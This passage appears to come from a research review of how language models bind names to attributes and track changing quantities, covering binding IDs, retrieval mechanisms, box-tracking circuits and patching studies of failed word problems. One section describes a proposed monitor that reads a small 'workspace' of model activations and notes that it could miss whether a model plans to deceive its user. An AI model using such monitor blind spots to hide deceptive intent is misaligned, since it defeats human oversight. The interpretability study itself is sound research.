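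Models also use the tags in multi-step reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA-65B had to go from a person to a country, from the country to its capital, and from the capital to a colour that someone living there likes. Swapping one set of tags lowered accuracy from 0.73–0.79 to about 0.25, and swapping both sets brought it back to 0.71–0.77.

Tags can fail when they are too similar. When the researchers gave two pairs tags that were close together, LLaMA-13B's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, and it recovered when they moved the tags further apart. A model could therefore have a working tagging system and still mix up two people whose tags are close together.

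### Direct binding and other exceptions

Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which Tulu-13B did not use binding IDs, a multiple-choice test about film reviews that listed the options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before the review. They used Tulu-13B, which has extra training in following instructions, because LLaMA-30B could not do the task.

Feng and Steinhardt took two prompts with the same options but opposite labels, and copied activations from one into the other. Copying only the activations at the end of each option, such as those for "ative" in "Negative" and the space after it, was almost enough to make the model switch labels. The text at those positions was the same in both prompts. If the model had used binding IDs, the activations there would have held the same word and tag, so copying them should have changed nothing. The model must have stored the label itself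 there, which they call direct binding.

Models could also use direct binding in "Ben has 5", because information about Ben can reach the position of the 5. These experiments do not show which method models use in word problems.

Later studies suggest that models don't keep information about each entity in one place. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that a single token position can hold information about more than one entity, in separate "slots" for the current entity and the previous one. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), two entities each had their own colours. At each entity's position, the other entity's colours were almost as easy to decode as its own, and the small difference disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that a model looks up a binding at its source when needed, rather than carrying it forward in a permanent slot.

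### Order in the list

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the information in a tag is closely related to an item's place in the list. They gave Llama 2 7B passages about the contents of seven boxes. In one, Box Z held the coffee, Box M the stone and Box H the map. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the activations of the box labels in the question. In the middle layers, these activations lined up along one direction in the order the passage mentioned the boxes.

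Moving an activation one step along this direction changed the answer for Box Z from "coffee" to "stone", and moving it two steps changed the answer to "map". The steps did not match the list perfectly, because three steps also gave "map" and four gave the fifth object, skipping the fourth. Dai and colleagues explain that the direction is a continuous scale, so a step may stay within one item's range or jump over the next.

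This is compatible with position independence because an item's order is not the same as its token position. Adding "I will find out that" to the start of the passage moves every box to a later token, but the first box is still first. Dai and colleagues found almost no correlation between the ordering direction and the number of added words. Feng and Steinhardt changed only the apparent token positions, after the model had formed its tags.

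The ordering direction also appeared in passages where the objects were not in the boxes, such as "The coffee and Box Z are scattered around". It therefore mainly encodes the order of mention, which the model can use to bind objects to boxes. Dai and colleagues studied only the activations in the question, so their results do not explain how the model assigns an order while processing the passage.

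### Three ways to retrieve an item

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models combine three retrieval mechanisms, and designed pairs of prompts to tell them apart. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They ran a model on the second prompt and saved the residual stream at the last token, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. Then they copied it into the run on the first prompt, where each mechanism would produce a different answer.

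| Mechanism | What the copied vector contains | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second place in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The name Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| No effect from the patch | | tea |

The positional mechanism selects whatever is second in the first prompt, while the lexical mechanism selects the item paired with Ann. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes the lexical mechanism as perhaps the most intuitive of the three, since it uses the identity of the entity in the question.

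Models need the reflexive mechanism because information cannot flow back to earlier tokens. Suppose the text is "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?" Since "tea" comes after "Tim", the model cannot store information about tea at the position of "Tim", but it can store a pointer back to "Tim" at the position of "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it to the name.

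The results in the table are consistent with the patched vector containing either a pointer to "pie" or the answer "pie" itself. To distinguish the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which does not appear in the first prompt. After the same patch, the model did not answer "cod". When they patched one layer later, it answered "cod". The earlier vector must have contained a pointer, which the model could not use because "cod" was not in the first prompt.

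The models supplemented position mainly with lexical retrieval when the answer came last in its group, as the number does in "Ben has 5". When the answer came first, as it does for "Who has 5 pens?", they used mainly reflexive retrieval.

### Longer lists

The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. Most of the results come from lists of 20 groups, each a set of items that belong together, such as Ann and ale. The positional mechanism controlled the answer almost completely for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers in the middle of the list. Many of the other answers there followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism, and most of the rest were groups close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to.

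The patch is designed to make the mechanisms disagree, whereas in ordinary text they all point to the same answer, so this result does not mean that models fail 80 percent of questions about the middle of a list. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two mechanisms agree, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer they shared.

Longer lists also contain more text, so the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of the 20-group list. The results changed little, so the number of groups matters more than the length. But with much longer padding, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the positional one less precise.

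They then combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

```
score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²)
         + w_lex, if i = i_L
         + w_ref, if i = i_R
```

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so groups near i_P also receive some of the positional score. The curve is wider when i_P is in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add to the score of only one group. Their weights, w_lex and w_ref, also vary with position in the list.

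The formula's predicted probabilities for the possible answers had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma-2-2B's, where 1 is a perfect match. This measures how well the formula describes the patched model, not how often the model answers correctly. A version with only a precise positional mechanism scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely. For questions whose answer came last in its group, removing the lexical term lowered the similarity from 0.94 to 0.75.

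Models can also lose track of long lists when the names are ordinary. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested 30 open models on lists that assigned one task to each entity. It recorded the number of entities at which a model's recall first fell below the midpoint between chance and its score with one entity. The median was 3 for models with older training recipes and 16 for those with newer ones. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, so size alone did not help them. A weak model may therefore lose track of who has what in a story with four or five people, even if their names are familiar.

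### Differences between models

Models that do the same task may do it in different ways. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models, each with about a billion active parameters, on a passage that gave the city where each of two people lived, and disabled selected groups of attention heads. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, disabling heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy the most, by 32 and 38 points respectively. Disabling the five heads that seemed most involved in finding the right city lowered accuracy by 27 points in OLMo but only 9 in OLMoE.

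In Pythia 1B, disabling the corresponding five heads raised accuracy from 49 to 86 percent. These heads attended to both cities, and four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text. Xu concludes that they were interfering with the task, so a head can attend to the right answer without helping the model find it.

A model's design also affects how it retrieves items. Most of the models discussed so far encode token positions the same way in every layer. Many newer models, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, have a hybrid design that varies the position encoding between layers or omits it from some. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compared 13 models of the older design with 9 hybrid models on 29 binding tasks, using lists of 20 groups.

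Among answers that followed one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism accounted for 65 percent in Qwen2.5-72B and 22 percent in Gemma-4-2B. It was the most common mechanism in all 13 older models, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was the most common in all nine hybrids.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined small models that differed only in this part of their design. Removing position information from the layers that attend to the whole text roughly halved the ratio of positional retrieval to the other two kinds. Limiting some layers to nearby tokens did not by itself lower the ratio. Models without position information in the whole-text layers were better at finding several relevant items in a long text, but worse at telling similar items apart.

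### Roles in the verbalizable workspace

Some researchers hope to monitor a model by reading a small part of its residual stream as a list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) call this part the verbalizable workspace. They identified it by finding the direction for each vocabulary word that makes the model more likely to produce that word. The workspace accounts for 6 to 7 percent of the variation in activations.

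A list of words may leave out who did what to whom. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bag of Concepts?* that a sentence about a model planning to deceive its user contains the same concepts as one about a user planning to deceive the model. To test whether the workspace distinguishes such sentences, they used pairs like "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor", along with passives and other constructions that separate a person's role from the word order.

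A simple classifier was trained to predict a person's role from the activations at the end of the sentence. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Source of the activations | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Random part of the same size as the workspace | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| Workspace | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

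The models clearly represent the roles, but the workspace contains very little of that information. A monitor that reads only the workspace would probably miss the difference between the two sentences about deception.

The workspace may still play a part in binding. When Dawlah and colleagues removed its ten most active directions at the person's position, Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99 to 74 percent. On a comparison task, where the model had to recall which person matched a profession, accuracy stayed at 92 percent. Qwen3.6-27B lost only about 2 points on roles. Gemma-3-12B lost about 15, but it also got worse at the comparison task, so its result is inconclusive.

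They also tried to change the roles by pushing activations along a direction associated with being the one who acts. This changed the answers in two models, but it affected binding no more than a push for someone not in the sentence did. A separate check of their editing method failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak.

One of their tests bears on whether models represent roles the same way for every entity. They trained the classifier on two pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, and tested it on a third, such as driver and passenger. At the person's position, accuracy from the full residual stream was only 59 to 64 percent. That could mean roles are partly tied to particular words, which would make unfamiliar words riskier. But the test used only three pairs, and in Qwen accuracy was higher from a random part of the stream than from the whole (71 against 59 percent),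 so the results are too noisy to support a strong conclusion.

### Predictions for unfamiliar names

None of these studies compared familiar names with unfamiliar ones. The predictions below about when names should matter are inferences from the mechanisms the studies describe, not results.

A positional tag should work equally well for any name, because it records only whether an item is first or second. Lexical retrieval requires the model to represent Ovrik distinctly enough to match the name in the question to the same name in the text, and to no other. Reflexive retrieval has a similar requirement when the answer is a name, because the pointer has to identify that name. So unfamiliar names should do more harm when a model depends on the lexical or reflexive mechanism.

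A model should depend more on mechanisms other than the positional one as the number of entities grows. The positional mechanism works best for the first and last entities. A problem with two people has only those, but in a problem with 20, most people are in the middle.

More entities also mean more chances for a false match. Attention heads turn match scores into weights with a function called softmax. If the right name's score is higher than each of the others by g, and there are n names, the weight on the right name is:

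```
e^g / (e^g + n − 1)
```

Suppose g is 5 for familiar names and 3 for unfamiliar ones. These values are invented to show how the difference would grow.

| Number of names | Weight on the right name, g = 5 | Weight on the right name, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 83.4% |
| 20 | 88.7% | 51.4% |

The same loss of distinctness lowers the score by 4 points with two names and by 37 with twenty. The effect could therefore be small in problems about one or two people and still be large in longer ones.

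Even positional retrieval uses the name once. When the question is about Ben, the model must find Ben in the text before it can determine that he was second. An unfamiliar name could cause trouble at this step too, but matching a name to an earlier copy of itself does not require knowing anything about the name. Ovrik and Teblun might be easy to match because they look nothing alike, while two common names with similar representations might be harder. This step depends on how distinct the names are from each other, which is separate from how common they are. That would fit the results on code, where look-alike variable names did more harm than any other kind.

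When Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a name or pointer that matched nothing in the text, it relied on the positional mechanism, and its answers were scattered around the correct position in the list. So if an unfamiliar name weakens lexical retrieval, the model's wrong answers should tend to be the attributes of neighbouring entities in the list, a pattern that poor arithmetic would not produce.

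If hybrid models rely more on names, they should also be more sensitive to unfamiliar names, but the little evidence available does not support this. In MGSM-Pro, new names in English hurt Gemma 2 27B, which has the older design, far more than Gemma 3 27B, a hybrid. This is a weak test because the new names were ordinary and the models differ in much more than their position encoding.

### The names in these experiments

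The studies of binding mechanisms used names that are easy for a model to process. Feng and Steinhardt used only single-token names in their main task. Dai and colleagues drew on 523 single-token names, such as Alex and Dan, and Xu used 42. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used common names such as John and Mary, and Enouen and Galhotra reused those tasks. Dawlah and colleagues checked that every entity in their sentences was a single token.

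This choice is practical, because patching is simpler when each item occupies one position. Feng and Steinhardt had trouble with longer items in a task where the attributes were one-sentence biographies. Patching a person's name worked as usual, but patching a biography did not, because they patched only its first token. Even with single-token names, they had to patch the following token too, since it also contained binding information. A similar experiment on Ovrik would have to patch all of the name's fragments and probably the token after them.

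The box tasks are a partial exception to the use of familiar names. A label such as Box Z means nothing outside the passage, yet models still bind it to its contents, so binding does not require prior knowledge of the entity. But Z is a common token and clearly different from M or H. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found that tags that do not depend on the name also form in small models trained from scratch, though less reliably when training ties tokens to particular roles.

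All of these experiments also use facts that stay fixed, while the number of Ben's pens changes twice before the question.

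## How models keep track when quantities change

In the problem about Ana and Ben, Ben's total goes from 5 to 8 to 16. Neither 8 nor 16 appears in the text, so a model can't answer the question just by matching Ben to a number in the text. A language model could update Ben's total as it reads each sentence, or keep the starting number and the changes separate and combine them only when it reaches the question about Ben.

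| After reading | Updating along the way | Gathering at the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Ben has 5" | Ben: 5 | Ben: 5 |
| "Ana gives Ben 3" | Ben: 8 | Ben: 5, +3 |
| "Ben doubles what he has" | Ben: 16 | Ben: 5, +3, ×2 |
| "How many pens does Ben have?" | Look up 16 | Work out (5 + 3) × 2 |

A model that updates cannot replace the 5 at its original position, so it has to store the 8 at a later position and then ignore the 5. A model that gathers has to keep every event linked to the right person until it reaches the question.

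### Boxes and their contents

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the task that much of this research uses. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, take them out or move them. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". If Box 2 starts with an apple and an operation moves the book from Box 1 to Box 2, the answer is the apple and the book.

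Many questions of this kind can be answered without tracking changes, because most operations leave most boxes alone. Kim and Schuster found a similar problem in an earlier study, which had read the contents of beakers from models' activations with about 75 percent accuracy. In 87.6 percent of its cases, the beaker either had not changed or ended up empty, and accuracy on the rest was 3.1 percent. Kim and Schuster therefore reported results on their own task separately by how many operations had affected a box.

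GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the boxes' initial contents. The later text-davinci-003 still gave the full correct contents more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to a box. The GPT-3.5 models, which were trained on a lot of code, did better than the GPT-3 models. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to open models. Kim and Schuster suggest that models may learn to track changing values from code, since a program like the five lines about Ana and Ben can't be understood without tracking them.

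### A circuit for boxes that stay the same

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the attention heads that LLaMA-7B uses to track which object is in which box when no objects move. In one example, the apple is in Box F and the computer is in Box Q, and the text ends with "Box F contains the". They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another, and found 72 heads in four groups.

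| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Reader | 5 | First mention of Box F | Collect information about that part of the list |
| Position Detector | 20 | "F" in the final sentence | Look back to the first mention and pick up the object's position |
| Position Transmitter | 7 | Last token | Copy that position to the end of the text |
| Value Fetcher | 40 | Last token | Use the position to find "apple" and copy it |

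The Value Fetchers mainly receive the object's place in the list, which corresponds to positional retrieval. When Prakash and colleagues replaced each remaining head's output with its average, the model still answered 66 percent of questions correctly, the same as the full model. Random sets with the same number of heads scored zero.

Further training on arithmetic raised the full model's accuracy from 66 to 82 percent, although the arithmetic involved no boxes. The original 72 heads alone still reached 73 percent in one of the arithmetic-trained models. Copying the outputs of that model's Value Fetchers into the original LLaMA-7B closed the accuracy gap between the two. The training had apparently improved an existing lookup mechanism.

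The group names are approximate. Prakash and colleagues could not establish what the Structure Readers contribute, so they named that group after what it attends to. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI system re-examine the circuit, and the system found that several Value Fetchers did not consistently behave as described.

### Putting objects in and taking them out

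In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reintroduced operations that change an entity's state. They studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, and did most of the detailed work on CodeLlama-13B.

They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from the model's activations, to find out whether the model keeps an up-to-date record of every box. At the last token before the answer, probes that predicted which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box named in the question were right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model had apparently worked out the contents of that one box and little about the others. Probes also could not read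 the updated contents of a box from the sentences that changed them.

Tang and colleagues concluded that the model gathers the relevant events in parallel. If it had instead applied the operations in order across successive layers once it knew which box mattered, the box's earlier contents should have been easiest to read in earlier layers, but they found no such pattern.

The model handles an added object with a circuit much like the static one. Mostly different attention heads link the new object to its box, but they pass its position along the same directions in the residual stream.

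The model handles removal more crudely, seeming to mark the object itself as removed regardless of which box it was removed from. The researchers compared the model's logit for an object, the raw score it converts into a probability, with and without a sentence removing that object. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the removed object's score less, so that object fell behind the others. This happened even when the sentence was about a different box from the one in the question. Erasing the removal mark at the object's token made the model include the object again, whereas erasing the corresponding signal at the box label did not.

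In the original task, this shortcut always works because no object appears in two boxes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations where the shortcut should fail. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, when the hat is in Box 3 | 84 | 49 |
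| Remove the pill from Box 0, when Box 3 also has a pill | 56 | 27 |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | 62 | 1 |

Erasing the mark at the best layer corrected 66 and 73 percent of CodeLlama's failures in the first two situations, so the mark explains many of them. Erasing it corrected 24 percent in the third situation, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

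The example with two pills is the most relevant to word problems, in which several people often own the same kind of thing. The instruction to empty Box 0 of its pill is irrelevant to Box 3, yet it changes the answer about Box 3. That is a binding failure caused by irrelevant text, and it happens with words as ordinary as "pill". (The example with the hat is less clear, since a reader might assume that the text contains a mistake.)

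### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a different change, in which two boxes swap contents. For example, a text says that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, then swaps the items in R and S and asks what Box R contains. The model could rewrite the contents of both boxes at the swap, or it could leave the original list alone and, when asked about R, follow a pointer to the place where S was listed.

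Researchers tested whether the model rewrote the boxes' contents at the swap by copying activations between pairs of texts that differed in one respect, such as whether Box S held a sock or a cup. In the later layers, information about the sock travelled directly from the word "sock" in the original list to the answer. Information about the boxes travelled through the swap sentence and the question. The information about the sock did not pass through the new representation of Box R, which it should have done if the model had rewritten the contents at the swap.

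Oh and Demberg also copied activations from the full stop after the swap sentence. This affected the answer only for the box that the original question was about. Copying from the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect and affected the answer for all three boxes. So the model stores some information about the swap before it reaches the question, but not a complete new list.

They then traced a circuit with five groups of heads:

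1. Binding anchors write the identity of a box into the residual stream.
2. Swap position transmitters carry it along to the swap.
3. Position updaters use it to turn attention towards the other box's place in the list.
4. Dereferencers pass the updated pointer to the end of the text.
5. Answer retrievers follow the pointer to "sock" and raise its score.

The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing among the three objects would give 33.

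| Model | Full model | Circuit alone | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 89 | 34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 91 | 38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71 | 71 | 34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 84 | 38 | 40 of 1,024 |

Not every model has heads for all five steps of the circuit. Gemma-2-9B, for example, had no separate binding anchors left after the researchers removed heads that contributed little.

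To test whether the dereferencers carry a pointer, Oh and Demberg used a second text in which the answer was the first item in the list. They then ran the model on the original text, where the first item was the rabbit, and replaced only these heads' attention pattern with the one from the second text. In Gemma-2-9B, the score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control where the second text had different objects in the same places, the score for its answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. The heads were passing on a position in the list, and the model took the object from that position in the original text.

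The pointer seems to work through binding IDs. An attention head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at earlier positions and attends to the positions where they match. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the ID in the query shifted the balance of scores towards the wrong object by 4.25, and changing the IDs in the keys shifted it by 3.51. Changing both, which should make them match again, still left a shift of 1.57, compared with 0.48 for a random change. The effects were much smaller in Gemma-3-12B. In the two Llama models, the keys carried most of the information, and changing both the query and the keys did not cancel the shift in attention.

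### How well the two studies agree

Oh and Demberg consider their result consistent with that of Tang and colleagues. The evidence from both studies favours gathering, because models did most of the computation when the question came and did not rebuild the whole scene after each event. The models also did some preparation while reading, such as marking objects as removed or storing information about a swap.

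CodeLlama's removal mark is attached to the object and does not depend on the box, while the swap circuit works through the boxes. This difference may arise because Tang and colleagues' operations name the objects, whereas "swap the items" does not, so the model has to use the boxes to identify what moved. The two studies have no model in common, so the difference could also come from the models.

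Neither study involves arithmetic. The right answer is always a word from the text, so a pointer can lead to it, whereas Ben's 8 has to be calculated. Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mamidanna and colleagues in which language models solved multi-step mathematics questions without computing intermediate answers. That result would also fit gathering.

### Evidence for running totals

Transformers can learn a more organised way to combine changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examined models trained to work out the result of a series of reorderings. Some used an associative algorithm, which merges neighbouring changes and then merges the results, so a long series needs few layers. For Ben, "add 3" and "double" would merge into "double and add 6", which turns 5 into 16 without producing 8. Tang and colleagues suspect that merging changes was less useful to their models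 because their texts named the objects explicitly.

When researchers use a decoder to look for a model's running record, the decoder may be doing the tracking itself. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used stories in which people carry objects between rooms, and tried to read the location of every object from Qwen2.5-7B's activations after each sentence. Reading each sentence separately gave 46.2 percent accuracy, while a decoder that could carry information from one sentence to the next reached 98.1 percent. But the same decoder reached 98.5 percent when Liu gave it only the input vectors for the words of each sentence, before the language model had processed them, so it could evidently track the objects by itself.

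Changes like Ben's become difficult to track over long texts. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes setting a variable to a new value (x = 2) from changing it based on its old value (x = x + 5). To answer after "x = 2", a model needs only the latest assignment, but after "x = x + 5" it also needs the variable's history. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the first kind, but their accuracy fell to chance on the second kind and on swaps as the texts reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A word problem is far shorter, so these failures are weak evidence of how models would handle a story with two changes.

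The same benchmark compares small transformers with recurrent networks, which update a fixed-size state at each token. The recurrent networks, trained on up to 256 changes, handled increments perfectly even with 64,000. The transformers did not stay accurate far beyond their training lengths, as one would expect if they do not naturally keep a running total.

### Written steps as memory

Most models now solve word problems by writing out their reasoning. Once a model has written "Ben has 5 + 3 = 8 pens", the 8 is part of the text, and the model can look it up in the next step like any other fact. Written steps also allow more computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for producing each token, but every token it writes gives it another pass through all of them.

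Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a further benefit of written steps. CodeLlama does have a removal signal at the box label that could tie a removal to the right box, but the signal weakens as the operations go on. Written steps would break the problem into shorter stretches, so less of the signal would be lost in each.

Writing totals into the text can also cause errors. The text now has both a 5 and an 8 next to Ben's name, and a model that looks up the 5 will double it and answer 10 instead of 16. If the model writes "Ben has 12 + 3 = 15 pens", it will answer 30 even if every later step is correct, though a reader can see where the mistake happened. The "Given" lists in the structured prompts that Długosz and colleagues tested recorded only the starting values, so they would not help a model keep track of later totals.

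Writing out the steps could make unfamiliar names matter less if the model writes only the arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16", because it needs the name only to find the right numbers at the start. It could make them matter more if the model repeats the name in every sentence, since it has to match the name each time. The circuit studies do not settle this, because their models answered immediately, without writing out steps.

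### Familiar and unfamiliar objects

Neither Tang and colleagues nor Oh and Demberg varied how familiar the names were. Both used everyday objects in boxes labelled with numbers or letters. Oh and Demberg, like Prakash and colleagues, used only objects whose names are single tokens.

Kim and Schuster did vary familiarity, by training the small model T5 on texts about rare objects, such as a pomelo and a furby, and testing it on common ones. Accuracy fell only slightly. It fell much more when they also changed the wording of the operations, for example from "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3" to a sentence about picking up a furby and placing it in a container. However, the hypothesis is about the reverse change, from common names to rare ones.

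*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) provides a more direct test. In its short stories, someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between places such as a box and a drawer. The objects were ordinary things such as a key, things with invented names such as "pothlard", or things that do not belong in a drawer, such as a volcano or happiness. The models included Pythia and OLMo 2 in many sizes, as well as two models with about 70 billion parameters.

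Accuracy with the unusual objects stayed within 3 percentage points of that with the ordinary ones. The models did distinguish the two, assigning the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10<sup>17</sup> times lower. The two largest models were close to perfect and had little room to improve or decline, but the Pythia models' accuracy ranged from 53.5 to 89.6 percent, so a large effect should have been visible in at least some of them. Since the objects are the entities in these stories, this is good evidence that unfamiliar names alone do not disrupt tracking.

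In one of the two question formats, models had to prefer a correct continuation of the story to an incorrect one. In several of the published examples, the incorrect continuation mentions a place that never appeared in the story, so a model could reject it without tracking anything. The other format avoids this problem because models had to name the location themselves, and unfamiliar objects had no effect there either.

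The stories also leave out much of what makes Ana and Ben's problem difficult. Each has only one person, so a model can't confuse two owners, and her name is an ordinary one such as Dora or Lila. An object's latest location replaces the previous one, whereas Ben's new total has to be calculated from his old one.

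## Activation patching on word problems that models fail

Researchers have traced binding circuits mostly in tasks that models get right. Two studies from 2026 instead apply activation patching to word problems that models fail. One covers failures that appear when names or number formats change, and the other covers failures caused by an irrelevant clause.

### Renamed problems in three small models

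Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made new versions of 677 GSM8K problems. They replaced every character's name in 341 problems and changed the format of the numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested three models on both versions, then took 60 problems per model where the answer had changed between versions and tried to rescue them by patching or switching off part of a layer.

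| Model | Flips with new names | Flips with new number formats | Rescued by patching | Rescued by switching off one MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

The high flip rates for new names are weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliar names, because the researchers did not compare common names with rare ones. They drew the replacements at random from a pool designed to avoid demographic bias, so a new name could easily be more common than the one it replaced.

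They also counted only the problems that went from right to wrong, and chance alone can produce many of those. If a model had a 75 percent chance of solving each problem whatever the names, 18.75 percent of problems would go from right to wrong, which is about Qwen's rate. Real problems vary in difficulty, so fewer would change by chance, and the new names may have caused some of the errors. The number of problems that went from wrong to right would help settle this, but the paper does not give it.

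Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, translated 250 GSM8K problems into Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects, then replaced names such as Lloyd with local ones such as Walid. Across three Gemma 4 models, changing only the names turned 159 right answers wrong and 152 wrong answers right, out of 3,570 pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but counting only the answers that became wrong would have given a flip rate of 4.5 percent. Changing the currency did more harm, turning 100 right answers wrong and 53 wrong answers right, out of 1,566 pairs.

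The rates for new number formats are suspiciously high. To flip on 63.1 percent of pairs, Mistral must have solved at least that share of the originals and at most 36.9 percent of the new versions. It is hard to see why "5 dollars" would be so much harder than "$5". The models may have copied the new format into their answers, and the scoring program may not have recognised it.

### What patching rescued

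For each of the 60 flips, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of the tokens that differed between the two versions with activations from the original problem, one layer at a time. They concluded that failures are localised in Llama-3, distributed across layers in Mistral and "entangled" in Qwen, where switching off MLPs (the parts of each layer that compute within one token position) rescued more failures than switching off attention. Since each category contains one model, they may describe only these three models.

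The 60 flips mix name changes with number-format changes, and the paper does not give separate patching results for each. Its averages for the switching-off experiment imply that name changes made up about 17 of the 60 in Mistral, 23 in Llama-3 and 15 in Qwen. Patching therefore rescued at least 6 of Llama-3's 23 name failures, even if it rescued all 37 of the number-format failures, and it could have rescued all 23.

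Qwen's score of zero is hard to believe, because patching at the earliest layers should correct nearly every failure in any model. If two versions of a problem have the same number of tokens, copying the original activations into every changed position before the first layer turns the new version back into the original, which the model solves. Qu and Gomes found close to full recovery at early layers when they patched a larger Qwen model.

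A more likely explanation is that the tokens did not line up. "$5" and "5 dollars" put the number in different positions, and two names can split into different numbers of tokens. Han and colleagues do not explain how they matched positions in such cases. A patch that restored only some mentions of a name would leave a problem partly about Ben and partly about Teblun. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains more generally that when a model needs two components together, restoring either one alone has no effect.

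Llama-3's 43 rescues are also weaker evidence than they seem. Switching off a single MLP rescued 46 of the same 60 failures, although it adds no information about the original names or numbers. Many of these failures must have been close calls, in which almost any disturbance could restore the right answer. A failure also counts as rescued if switching off the MLP works at any of the model's 32 layers. If each layer had an independent 4 percent chance of success, 73 percent of failures would count as rescued.

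Patching in activations from an unrelated problem, as a control, can show whether the original name matters. Abo Mokh and colleagues ran this control when they patched the words that differed between their two versions. At the best layer, the patched model answered 54.7 percent of problems correctly with activations from the matching problem and 52.3 percent with activations from a different problem. Patching an unrelated stretch of text gave 35.7 percent. Accuracy clearly depended on the position of the patch, but hardly on the particular name, place, currency or numeral. Han and colleagues report no such control.

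They did find that the model's predictions for the two versions diverged about two layers earlier in flipped pairs than in the rest, for example at layer 9.1 instead of 11.6 on average in Mistral. They measured this with the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token, and took the first layer where the predictions differed. That layer was a poor predictor of individual flips. Given one flipped and one unflipped pair, it would pick out the flipped one between 54 and 61 percent of the time, depending on the model. The comparison also pools both kinds of change. Number formats caused more flips and may also alter the model's predictions earlier, which could produce the same pattern.

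None of this shows that the models assigned quantities to the wrong people. Restoring an old name at an early layer can confirm that the new name caused a failure, but the model might have misread the name, chosen another operation or made an arithmetic error. Han and colleagues did not sort the wrong answers by type.

### From two stages to four

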